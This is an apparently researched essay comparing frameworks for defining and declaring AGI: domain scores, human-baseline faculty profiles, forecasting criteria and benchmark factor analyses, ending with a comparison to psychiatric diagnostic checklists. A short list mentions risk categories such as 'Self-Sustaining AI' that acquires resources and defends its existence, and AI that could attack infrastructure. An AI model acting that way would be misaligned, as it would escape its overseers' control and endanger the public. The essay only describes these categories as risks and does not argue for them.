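| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images, combining the senses |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
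| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Made-up facts, fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, parts of perception and generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

The zeros for long-term memory storage are the most striking result. The sample questions for this domain are easy by human standards, such as summarising the end of a draft novel the user showed the system yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the models as having a kind of amnesia, because they have to relearn the context in every interaction.

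In the table, 12 points of the 30-point rise came from handling images and sound: six in auditory processing, four in visual processing and two in working memory. GPT-4 could not handle images or sound at all in this assessment. Another 13 points came from mathematics and reasoning, and none came from long-term memory or speed.

Nobody can run this framework as an automatic test. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give examples and sometimes name a dataset, but usually treat success on the dataset as necessary but not sufficient. Graders can use the best tests available at the time and reword questions to catch a model that has memorised the answers. This should keep the definition useful for longer than a fixed set of questions would.

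However, the score depends on who gives it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade systems themselves and publish different estimates, leaving readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. This is fine for a research discussion but would be a poor basis for a contract, because two honest graders could disagree about whether a model deserves two or three of the four points for induction.

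The scoring is compensatory only below the top of the scale. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the word AGI for a score of 100%, which requires full marks for every narrow ability, so their rule for declaring AGI is conjunctive. It is also stricter than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. They explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a college degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short.

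They also warn against relying on the total score. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would be seriously impaired, so they recommend publishing the full profile of scores. They keep AGI separate from economic measures and from dangerous abilities. A product like the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent, and an AI that could engineer a pandemic might arrive before or after AGI.

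In October 2025 the team thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is for GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

### Ten faculties and a human baseline

Burnell and colleagues think earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, left out parts of human cognition and did not compare systems with people rigorously enough. Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 is meant to fix both faults.

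Their list starts with eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The last two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

The DeepMind list by Burnell and colleagues differs a good deal from that of Hendrycks and colleagues, though both teams worked from research on human minds. Mathematics makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score but is not a separate faculty on the DeepMind list. DeepMind treats attention and metacognition as separate faculties, while Hendrycks and colleagues don't give them their own domains. Speed makes up another tenth of the Hendrycks score. Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want testers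 to measure it throughout.

In this procedure, testers first give the system a wide range of private tasks, each aimed at a particular ability and varied in format and difficulty. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Finally, they estimate what percentage of the people the system outperforms in each faculty, and the uncertainty in each estimate.

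The people in the DeepMind sample should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. This is a lower bar than Levels of AGI sets with "skilled adults". Most people with a high-school diploma have never drafted a contract, so an AI system could beat the median person in the sample at legal drafting and still be far worse than the median lawyer.

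Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median in any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten will probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They chose the 99th percentile over the best human score because the uncertainty in a maximum is hard to estimate. They would still want more evidence before drawing conclusions from this last profile, since no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

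Far fewer than half of people score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, which raises the proportion, but even if scores followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only one person in 11 would qualify. A system that qualifies therefore has broader abilities than the large majority of the sample, even if it beats only half of them in any single faculty.

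The paper's profiles describe imaginary systems because many of the necessary tests did not exist. Burnell and colleagues found the biggest gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and thought too many of the good existing tests were public. To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests, invited people to design tests for those four faculties and executive functions. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes, with submissions due by 16 April and results on 1 June.

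Turn Bench, a set of simple strategy games, won one of the prizes in the executive-functions track. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by its co-designer zxsimon, describes how models lost these games. In one game, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. Anthropic's Claude Haiku put five days into a farm that it could no longer finish in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. In a battle game with hidden strengths and weaknesses, the Chinese model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but kept trying alternatives until about turn 13, when the strengths reversed.

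These are recognisable failures of planning and flexibility, and a test of general knowledge would have missed them. But Turn Bench falls well short of the procedure that Burnell and colleagues describe. The five people who tried the games found them easy, but they are hardly a representative sample. The designer also doubts that a score measures ability alone, since it depends on how the tester words the instructions, and admits having no evidence that success in the games carries over to real work. Burnell and colleagues similarly admit that they have theoretical reasons to expect each faculty on their list to matter in practice, but that researchers still have to demonstrate it.

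### Whether human categories fit machines

Psychologists grouped abilities by how they vary among people, and machines may vary in different ways. GPT-4 lost all 20 points for visual and auditory processing, and another eight for working memory, because it couldn't handle images or sound. So 28 of the 73 points it lost came from what an engineer might call one missing feature. A deaf mathematician would also lose most of the auditory points, and no one would conclude that she lacked general intelligence.

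Some machine abilities also have no human equivalent. Language models take in text directly, while people have to see, hear or touch it. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They accept that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines, and expect AI systems to develop abilities that do not fit their list.

A good reply to this objection is that declaring AGI means claiming that a machine can match people, so a list of what people can do is the right thing to check, however the machine's own abilities are organised. This justifies the items on the list better than their weights. The definition of AGI doesn't make hearing exactly as important as reasoning, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable.

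GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and nothing for long-term memory storage, so a mathematics test would have been no guide to its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies which found that many AI capabilities are closely correlated with the amount of computing power used in training. A supporter of single tests might therefore ask whether ten domains are necessary, but a correlation across many models doesn't guarantee balance within any one of them.

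### Whether tools and long contexts count

Developers often make up for a model's weaknesses with its strengths or with outside software. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make a system look more general than it is.

Their first example is the context window, the amount of material a model can consider at once. A programmer can put an entire codebase into a large context window, and the model will appear to remember it. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as using working memory in place of long-term storage. It takes a lot of computation, it can overload the model's attention, and they say it fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. They would prefer a component that continually adjusts the model's weights as it gains experience.

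The second example is search. A model that often makes up facts can look them up in a database or on the internet before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this hides two weaknesses. The model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting memory of its own experiences that it can update.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how their products work inside, and outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest. Even if they could, the model's score would be a poor measure of the product people use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain has specialised parts too. For memory, they want testers to measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, regardless of how it does so.

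Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an example. Tools can also defeat a test's purpose, as when a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, which then measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues therefore want testers to decide for each test which tools to allow, and to give human test-takers the same ones.

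Part of this disagreement can be tested by experiment. If long contexts really fail on work that lasts for weeks, a test that lasts for weeks will show it, and nobody has to ban long contexts in advance. If a system handled such work reliably and at a reasonable cost, critics could object only to how it did so, which judges should ignore under Morris and colleagues' first principle. Suspicion of workarounds is most justified in short tests. A system can recall a shopping list from an hour ago by keeping the whole conversation in its context, but this is poor evidence that it will remember a customer's preferences next month.

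How a test treats written notes can decide whether a system qualifies as AGI. A product that kept good written notes might do well on the DeepMind memory tests but get little or no credit from a strict grader under the Hendrycks framework, where a zero for storage is enough to rule out AGI.

### Eight out of ten, or all four

Some lists have an explicit pass rule. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI progress, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agree that success on eight would be "strong evidence" of generality.

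Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults to be capable of four of the tasks: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate obituaries and learning a new video game. Two require an expert's ability: producing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines and writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases. The last four are at the limits of human ability: writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-quality discoveries and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in robotics.

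A system can meet the rule in 56 ways: 45 combinations of exactly eight tasks, ten of exactly nine, and one of all ten. Any two systems that pass must have at least six tasks in common, a larger overlap than two patients with metabolic syndrome must have. A system also needs to pass at least two of the four hardest tasks, because there are only six others. Almost no human could meet the rule, so it works better as evidence that a system has gone beyond ordinary human ability than as a minimum standard for AGI.

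Even so, the two permitted failures can be any two. A system that could not follow a film or learn a video game would pass if it did the other eight tasks, although most teenagers can do both. Marcus later co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which allows no weaknesses.

Marcus and Brundage leave a lot to a panel of judges they must both agree on. Ten entirely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed, and the judges may decide how general the successful systems are. The judges must also decide whether a task is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. AI could get credit for a task nobody had attempted, so the judges may have to estimate what a system would have done. The mathematics task became more precise after a mathematician raised concerns, and now requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas.

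Metaculus uses a conjunctive rule. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked forecasters on the site to date the first system that meets four criteria. The prediction market Manifold reproduces them in a copy of the question:

- The system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to expose it.
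- With suitable robotic parts and written instructions, it assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.
- On a set of questions from many fields that Hendrycks and other colleagues compiled, it gets at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer.

The third criterion combines two rules. A system can make up for 80% in law with 100% in physics, but it fails if it scores 74% in any subject. It cannot make up for failing one of the four criteria by doing well on the others. A system that did every office job perfectly but could not put together a model car would not count as general, so the forecasts depend on progress in robotics, while the Marcus-Brundage bet does not.

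The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its answers or describe its progress while it assembles the car. This requirement is meant to stop someone from joining four specialised programs together and calling the result general. The Turing test and the model car each require only one demonstration, which makes it easier to settle whether a system qualifies but gives little evidence of how reliably it could repeat the performance.

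The question can be settled by a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developer that its system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts, whichever comes first. A developer could therefore settle the question without a public test if others found its statement credible.

In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast for such a system was October 2033. By early December 2026, it had moved to 15 April 2030. The site's forecast for its easier question, about the first "weakly general" system, was August 2027 in October 2025 and has hardly changed since.

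## The case for capability profiles with no AGI verdict

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that there will be a date when the first general AI system arrives, so they reject the premise of any forecast of that date. They would drop the scheme in which AI progresses from narrow systems through AGI to superintelligence. They do not propose a format for reporting results, but the obvious one is a capability profile, like the dimensional scores that some psychiatrists prefer to diagnoses.

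### Why a single score is arbitrary

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against what they call the linear model of intelligence, in which every intelligent being has at least a rough place on one scale from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But there are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no privileged way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. Generality therefore has many dimensions, and there is no natural way to combine them into a single score.

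In their thought experiment, someone builds the best scoring model they can, called Model X. They sort tasks into types, weight each type, measure a system on all of them and combine the results, perhaps with a penalty for serious incompetence at anything important. The system scores 3.56. Someone else can always build a Model Y that is about as plausible but gives a very different result, and no fact about the system makes either model the right one.

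GPT-5's overall score under the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues changes across three defensible weightings of the ten domains. It scored 57% with all domains weighted equally. It would score 66% if knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning counted double, and 49% if the three memory domains and vision counted double instead.

Some comparisons come out the same however the domains are weighted. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no weighting can put GPT-4 ahead. The weights matter when one system is better in some domains and worse in others, as current AI is when compared with people. They also matter whenever a score is compared with a cut-off.

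Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", with a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike the human one. An error no person would make, such as an image classifier mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, therefore does not prove that a system isn't intelligent, though critics often take it as proof. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A high IQ test score also does not show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to accompany such a score in people.

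Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines work differently from brains. If they are right, a rule that requires a system to meet every criterion, such as the one Hendrycks and colleagues use, may set an odd standard. A system could outperform people at nearly everything and still never qualify as AGI because of one or two weaknesses that hardly affected its usefulness.

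Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a system can be more or less general. But the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, and told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, doubts measurements of human intelligence too. He regards IQ tests as snapshots of what a culture currently values. Today's teenagers pass calculus classes that would have been out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but he does not think this makes them more intelligent.

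### Dangers that need not wait for AGI

A more practical argument for profiles is that the abilities governments worry about may not arrive together. Hendrycks and colleagues do define AGI, but they also list six other kinds of "strategically relevant" AI that could come before or after it:

- **Pandemic AI** could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.
- **Cyberwarfare AI** could plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, such as energy grids and financial systems.
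- **Self-Sustaining AI** could operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- **Recursive AI** could do all the research and development needed to create markedly better AI, without human input.
- **Superintelligence** would greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest.
- **Replacement AI** would do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones.

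Under their scoring rule, AGI requires full marks for rhythm and musical judgment, but an attack on an energy grid requires neither. A government that waited for AGI before preparing for such attacks might prepare too late, which is a good reason to set safety thresholds for particular capabilities. Superintelligence might also arrive before AI becomes humanlike. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect humanlike AI first could be caught off guard.

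### Declaring AGI without a cut-off

One can reject every fixed cut-off and still say that AGI has arrived, as Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, and David Danks of the University of Virginia did in a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their argument and collects philosophers' replies.

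Chen and his co-authors agree that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary". They note that people recognise clear cases without one, since a human being has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. People also credit one another with general intelligence on the basis of conversation and problem-solving, without examining anyone's brain. Chen and his co-authors want to judge machines the same way, and write that "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." They think language models have already provided stronger evidence than anyone demands of an individual person.

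Some who credit language models with intelligence answer the usual objections with comparisons. To the objection that models do nothing until prompted, they reply that an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that people would credit an alien with intelligence even if it communicated only by radio. They grant that models need far more examples than children do, but argue that a chess master's skill is the same whether it took ten years to acquire or one.

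Several philosophers thought this argument was hasty. Daniel Story noted that the commentary starts from a human standard, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, but later dismisses the demand for a body as bias towards humans. Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. In principle, a large enough look-up table could store a good reply to everything a person might type, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He compared the problem to identifying fruit by sight, which is good enough in a grocery store unless the shopper knows that somebody has been making convincing imitations.

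Maudlin's objection has little force against definitions of AGI that depend only on what a system can do, but a weaker version still matters. A person's good answer to a hard legal question is evidence of many other abilities, because those abilities usually go together in people. The same answer from a machine supports fewer conclusions unless machine abilities go together too.

Chen and his co-authors also don't say how much evidence is enough or what would count against their conclusion, so two judges could read the same results and disagree, with no rule to settle it. They assume that people have general intelligence, which Gopnik denies, and set aside the opposing view as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

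### Measuring how many dimensions there are

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. Researchers can measure these correlations. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the two extremes as statistical models. In one, every benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, which is the naive assumption behind many leaderboards. In the other, one general ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common.

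To find out where the truth lies, researchers borrow the methods that psychologists used to find the g factor, with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of cognitive tests:

1. They collect the scores of many models on the same benchmarks.
2. They rescale each benchmark so that its average is zero and its scores are equally spread out.
3. They calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.
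4. They find the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures as much as possible of the differences between models, and report its share of the total variance.

The first principal component is the weighted combination of standardized benchmark scores that captures the largest share of their total variance. If every pair of *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, and *r* is not negative, that share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*. For 12 benchmarks, it is 8% if they are uncorrelated, 54% if the correlation is 0.5, and 82% if it is 0.8. Factor analysis is a related method that tries to separate what the benchmarks share from what is specific to each one.

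Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published the first such study of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed models up to the GPT-3 generation and found three moderately correlated factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. The sample was small and the statistical model fitted poorly, although a second method gave similar results.

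Larger samples pointed towards one dominant dimension. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took thousands of models from the Hugging Face repository, removed near-duplicates, and found an average correlation between tests of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, extracted a general capability score to test whether supposed safety benchmarks merely measured general capability. One component captured most of the variance.

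Three studies from 2026 support their view. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found one factor in widely used benchmarks and concluded that many of them measure the same thing. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer tracked the general factor across successive generations of models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu used a July 2026 leaderboard to examine whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything distinct.

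| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| Ren and colleagues, base models | 27 | 12 | 78% by one component |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 71% by one component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
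| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% by one component |

The last two samples come from larger collections of 39 models and 14 benchmarks (Krakauer) and 421 model configurations (Zhu), but most of the models were missing at least one score. In people, a general factor typically explains 40 to 50% of the variance, which is less than it explains in AI models on these tests.

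The number of factors depends partly on how strictly the researcher screens them. Zhu kept a factor only if it was larger than random data of the same size would produce, and one factor passed. Zhu also mentions a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that used a looser rule and found eight.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI relies on this common dimension to compare models that have never taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

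score = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With α at 2, a model one unit more capable should score 88%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

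GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 2.65. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year. These numbers have no meaning on their own, so Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete by how long the task takes people. The capability score, which pools many tests, accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark.

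The method assumes that capability has only one dimension, so it cannot show that it does. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe a model and that they used one for simplicity. The prediction errors are more informative. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind concentrate on different abilities.

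### What the common factor might be

Newer AI models usually have more computing power, more data and better training methods. These could improve several unrelated abilities at once, and so produce a common factor in benchmarks. Similarly, among children between three and fifteen, taller children tend to know more words because they tend to be older.

Krakauer adds other reasons for the correlations. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, design each model to improve on the last, and optimise for benchmarks they already know. He distinguishes a general factor, which is a statistical summary, from a general ability that causes good performance everywhere, and the correlations establish only the general factor.

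One check is to compare models as if they were all the same age. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model fell above or below it. The first component's share dropped from 90% to 77%. In a similar analysis by Zhu, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but his sample was small enough that the true drop could be zero. A large common factor remained in both analyses. Zhu also points out that release date is a proxy for real progress, so removing its effect also removes some of that progress.

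Models released on the same day can still differ greatly in size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, therefore controlled for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Across 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard, this reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained only part of the correlation. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns concluded that the factor was largely a proxy for size.

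Kearns's alternative model has two large factors instead of one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the common variance. Unlike the ordinary analysis, it includes model size and allows for scores flattening out near the top and bottom of a test. The second change seems to have split the dominant factor, because Kearns got almost the same two factors when he allowed for the flattening but left out model size. Zhu tried a similar correction on his own data and the dominant factor became larger, so the result may depend on the particular benchmarks.

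The choice of tests also matters, because a factor extracted mostly from text tests is good evidence only about text tests. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from one collection of multiple-choice questions, and none tested spatial ability. They acknowledge that this may have inflated their general factor, and they avoid calling it general intelligence. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of his main analysis because too few models had scores on it.

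Krakauer also thinks the general factor is weakening as models specialise. Its share on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. But he recognises that the two groups, of eight and four models, are far too small to establish a trend. Zhu's larger and more recent sample still has one dominant factor.

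Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that, once he removes the first component, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. But an average of about −0.25 is expected whether or not the abilities conflict. His five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, so subtracting it leaves five remainders that add up to nearly zero for every model, and if one is high, the others have to be low to offset it. The pattern within the correlations may be more informative, since competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and programming.

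### Why models can be both uniform and jagged

A strong common factor might seem to refute the claim that AI has a jagged profile. In fact the two are compatible, as three imaginary models show:

| Model | Mathematics | Long-term memory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2 |
| B | 80 | 4 |
| C | 90 | 6 |

The model that is best at mathematics is also best at memory, and the correlation across the three models is perfect, so a single factor explains 100% of the variance. But all three models are good at mathematics and very bad at remembering things.

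Factor analysis misses this because its second step, rescaling every benchmark to an average of zero, removes the evidence that all the models do poorly on memory. A test that every model fails completely has no variance and drops out of the analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, so comparing those two models would not show that the ability was missing.

The common factor describes how models differ from one another, while a declaration of AGI compares a model with people. Someone who knows that model C beats model A on ten benchmarks can reasonably expect C to win on an eleventh, but still doesn't know whether C would match an ordinary adult on it. The evidence therefore supports using a single score to rank models much better than it supports using one to declare AGI, which still requires a profile with a human baseline.

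### Whether profiles predict better

A profile would do more than describe a model in fuller detail if it also predicted how the model would do on new tasks. Zhu tested a simple version of this with the 96 models that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. He held out one benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven, using either their average or three separate factors. To prevent data leakage, he recalculated the factors without the models whose scores he was predicting.

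For the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, the plain average accounted for 77% of the variation in scores, and the three factors for 81%. The improvement was clear on three of the four. The factors also helped on most of the other eight benchmarks, so their advantage wasn't limited to economic tasks. But it held only for linear prediction methods. The plain average did better with methods based on decision trees, although those made larger errors overall.

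A gain of four percentage points is modest. Someone who wants a rough ranking of models would lose little by using the average, but someone choosing a model for a particular job would benefit from the separate scores, which is why Zhu recommends reporting them. Three factors are also much cruder than Google DeepMind's proposed ten-faculty profile. The held-out benchmarks resembled the ones used to predict them, so his tests do not show how well either the average or the separate scores would predict performance in a workplace.

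### If researchers give up the word

Even if profiles are the most accurate way to describe AI systems, few legislators or voters will study ten separate scores, and many people will still ask whether AGI has arrived. If researchers decline to give a verdict, companies with products to sell will give one instead. Gopnik's remark about marketing is a good reason to distrust the term, but it also suggests why the term will last, since a slogan can succeed without scientists' approval. OpenAI's president, for example, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" without an agreed definition of AGI.

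Simple totals are also hard to suppress. Hendrycks and colleagues warned against relying on theirs, and Fortune still reported the 57%.

Supporters of profiles can offer lawmakers more specific terms, such as the six kinds of AI on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. These terms still need cut-offs. For example, somebody would have to decide how much human help a system could receive and still count as Cyberwarfare AI. But regulators could use the rule's purpose to decide, by asking at what point the system would let an attacker do serious damage that he could not do without it. They have no comparable purpose to help them decide how much musical judgment should count towards AGI.

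New words can also change how people think. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that some researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field began, preferred the name "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence". The magazine suggests that a similarly dull name for AGI might make people slower to treat machines as human or to fear an apocalypse. But some governments' official strategies already refer to AGI, so replacing the term would mean persuading those governments to rewrite their documents.

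A middle course would let people declare AGI on accumulated evidence, as Chen and his co-authors do, but expect them to publish a profile with the declaration. Readers could then see which weaknesses the speaker had excused. This would work for public debate, where people can go on disagreeing. It would help less with a contract or law that already mentions AGI without defining it, because a judge would have to rule yes or no on whether the condition has been met.

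## What psychiatry found when it diagnosed by checklist

Psychiatrists had to give yes-or-no answers about poorly understood conditions long before the debate over AGI began. They have no blood test for depression or schizophrenia, but treatment, insurance payments and some public benefits depend on the diagnosis. American psychiatrists have used checklists for most of these diagnoses since 1980, and researchers have studied the results closely.

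### Why psychiatrists wanted explicit criteria

The first two editions of the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual (DSM), published in 1952 and 1968, had no specific criteria. *An insider's view of the new diagnostic and statistical manual* describes both as open to interpretation and full of theoretical influences, at a time when psychoanalysis dominated American psychiatry. In *DSM-5*, Nemeroff, Weinberger and colleagues (2013) recall a common observation from those years, that a patient's diagnosis depended mainly on where the psychiatrist had trained.

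About fifty years ago, the US–UK Diagnostic Project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*). In part of the research, doctors in both countries judged the same patients from videotaped interviews, so differences between American and British patients could not explain the gap.

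New psychiatric drugs added to the pressure. Researchers testing a drug needed groups of similar patients, and a 1962 amendment to American law required that prescription drugs treat specific diseases, according to *Social inequality, scientific inequality, and the future of mental illness*.

In 1970 Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis, proposed a way to find out whether a diagnosis picks out something real. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* lists their five phases:

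1. **Clinical description:** doctors describe what the patients have in common.
2. **Laboratory studies:** researchers look for a physical or chemical finding that goes with the condition.
3. **Delimitation from other disorders:** doctors exclude patients who may have something else.
4. **Follow-up studies:** researchers see what happens to the patients later. If many of them turn out to have other illnesses, the original group was a mixture.
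5. **Family studies:** researchers check whether the condition is more common among patients' relatives.

The phases work as a loop, so researchers can rewrite the description after a disappointing follow-up study. In 1972 the St. Louis group published explicit criteria for a number of disorders, known as the Feighner criteria after the paper's first author, John Feighner. They became a model for DSM-III, which the association published in 1980.

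DSM-III listed the signs of each disorder and how many a patient needed for a diagnosis, and left out theories about causes. The people who wrote it knew that agreement between doctors would not prove the diagnoses valid. Montero-Espinoza (2025) explains in *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* that they hoped validation would follow once doctors were using the same words for the same patients.

### How often doctors agree

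Raw agreement is a poor measure of reliability, because two doctors who guess will sometimes give the same answer. Researchers therefore use kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the doctors always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two doctors see the same 100 patients and each diagnose depression in 20. They both diagnose it in 12 patients and both rule it out in 72, so they agree on 84%. By chance, they would both diagnose it in 4% of patients (0.2 × 0.2) and both rule it out in 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68%. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

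The same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68 if each doctor had diagnosed depression in half the patients, because chance agreement would then be 50%. Kappas from clinics with different mixes of patients are therefore not strictly comparable.

Boberg and colleagues collected kappas from four well-known studies: a 1974 reanalysis of older research, a 1977 test of explicit criteria from before DSM-III, and two field trials, in which clinicians try a manual's criteria on real patients.

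| Diagnosis | 1974 reanalysis | 1977 study | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mania or bipolar disorder | 0.41 (all mood disorders) | 0.82 | 0.83 (all mood disorders) | 0.56 |
| Depression | Included above | 0.55 | Included above | 0.28 |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The DSM-III figures look excellent, but the DSM-5 figures, published in 2013, look about as poor as those from the 1970s. In the imaginary clinic above, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that the second doctor confirmed only eight or nine of the first doctor's 20 diagnoses of depression, compared with the four expected by chance.

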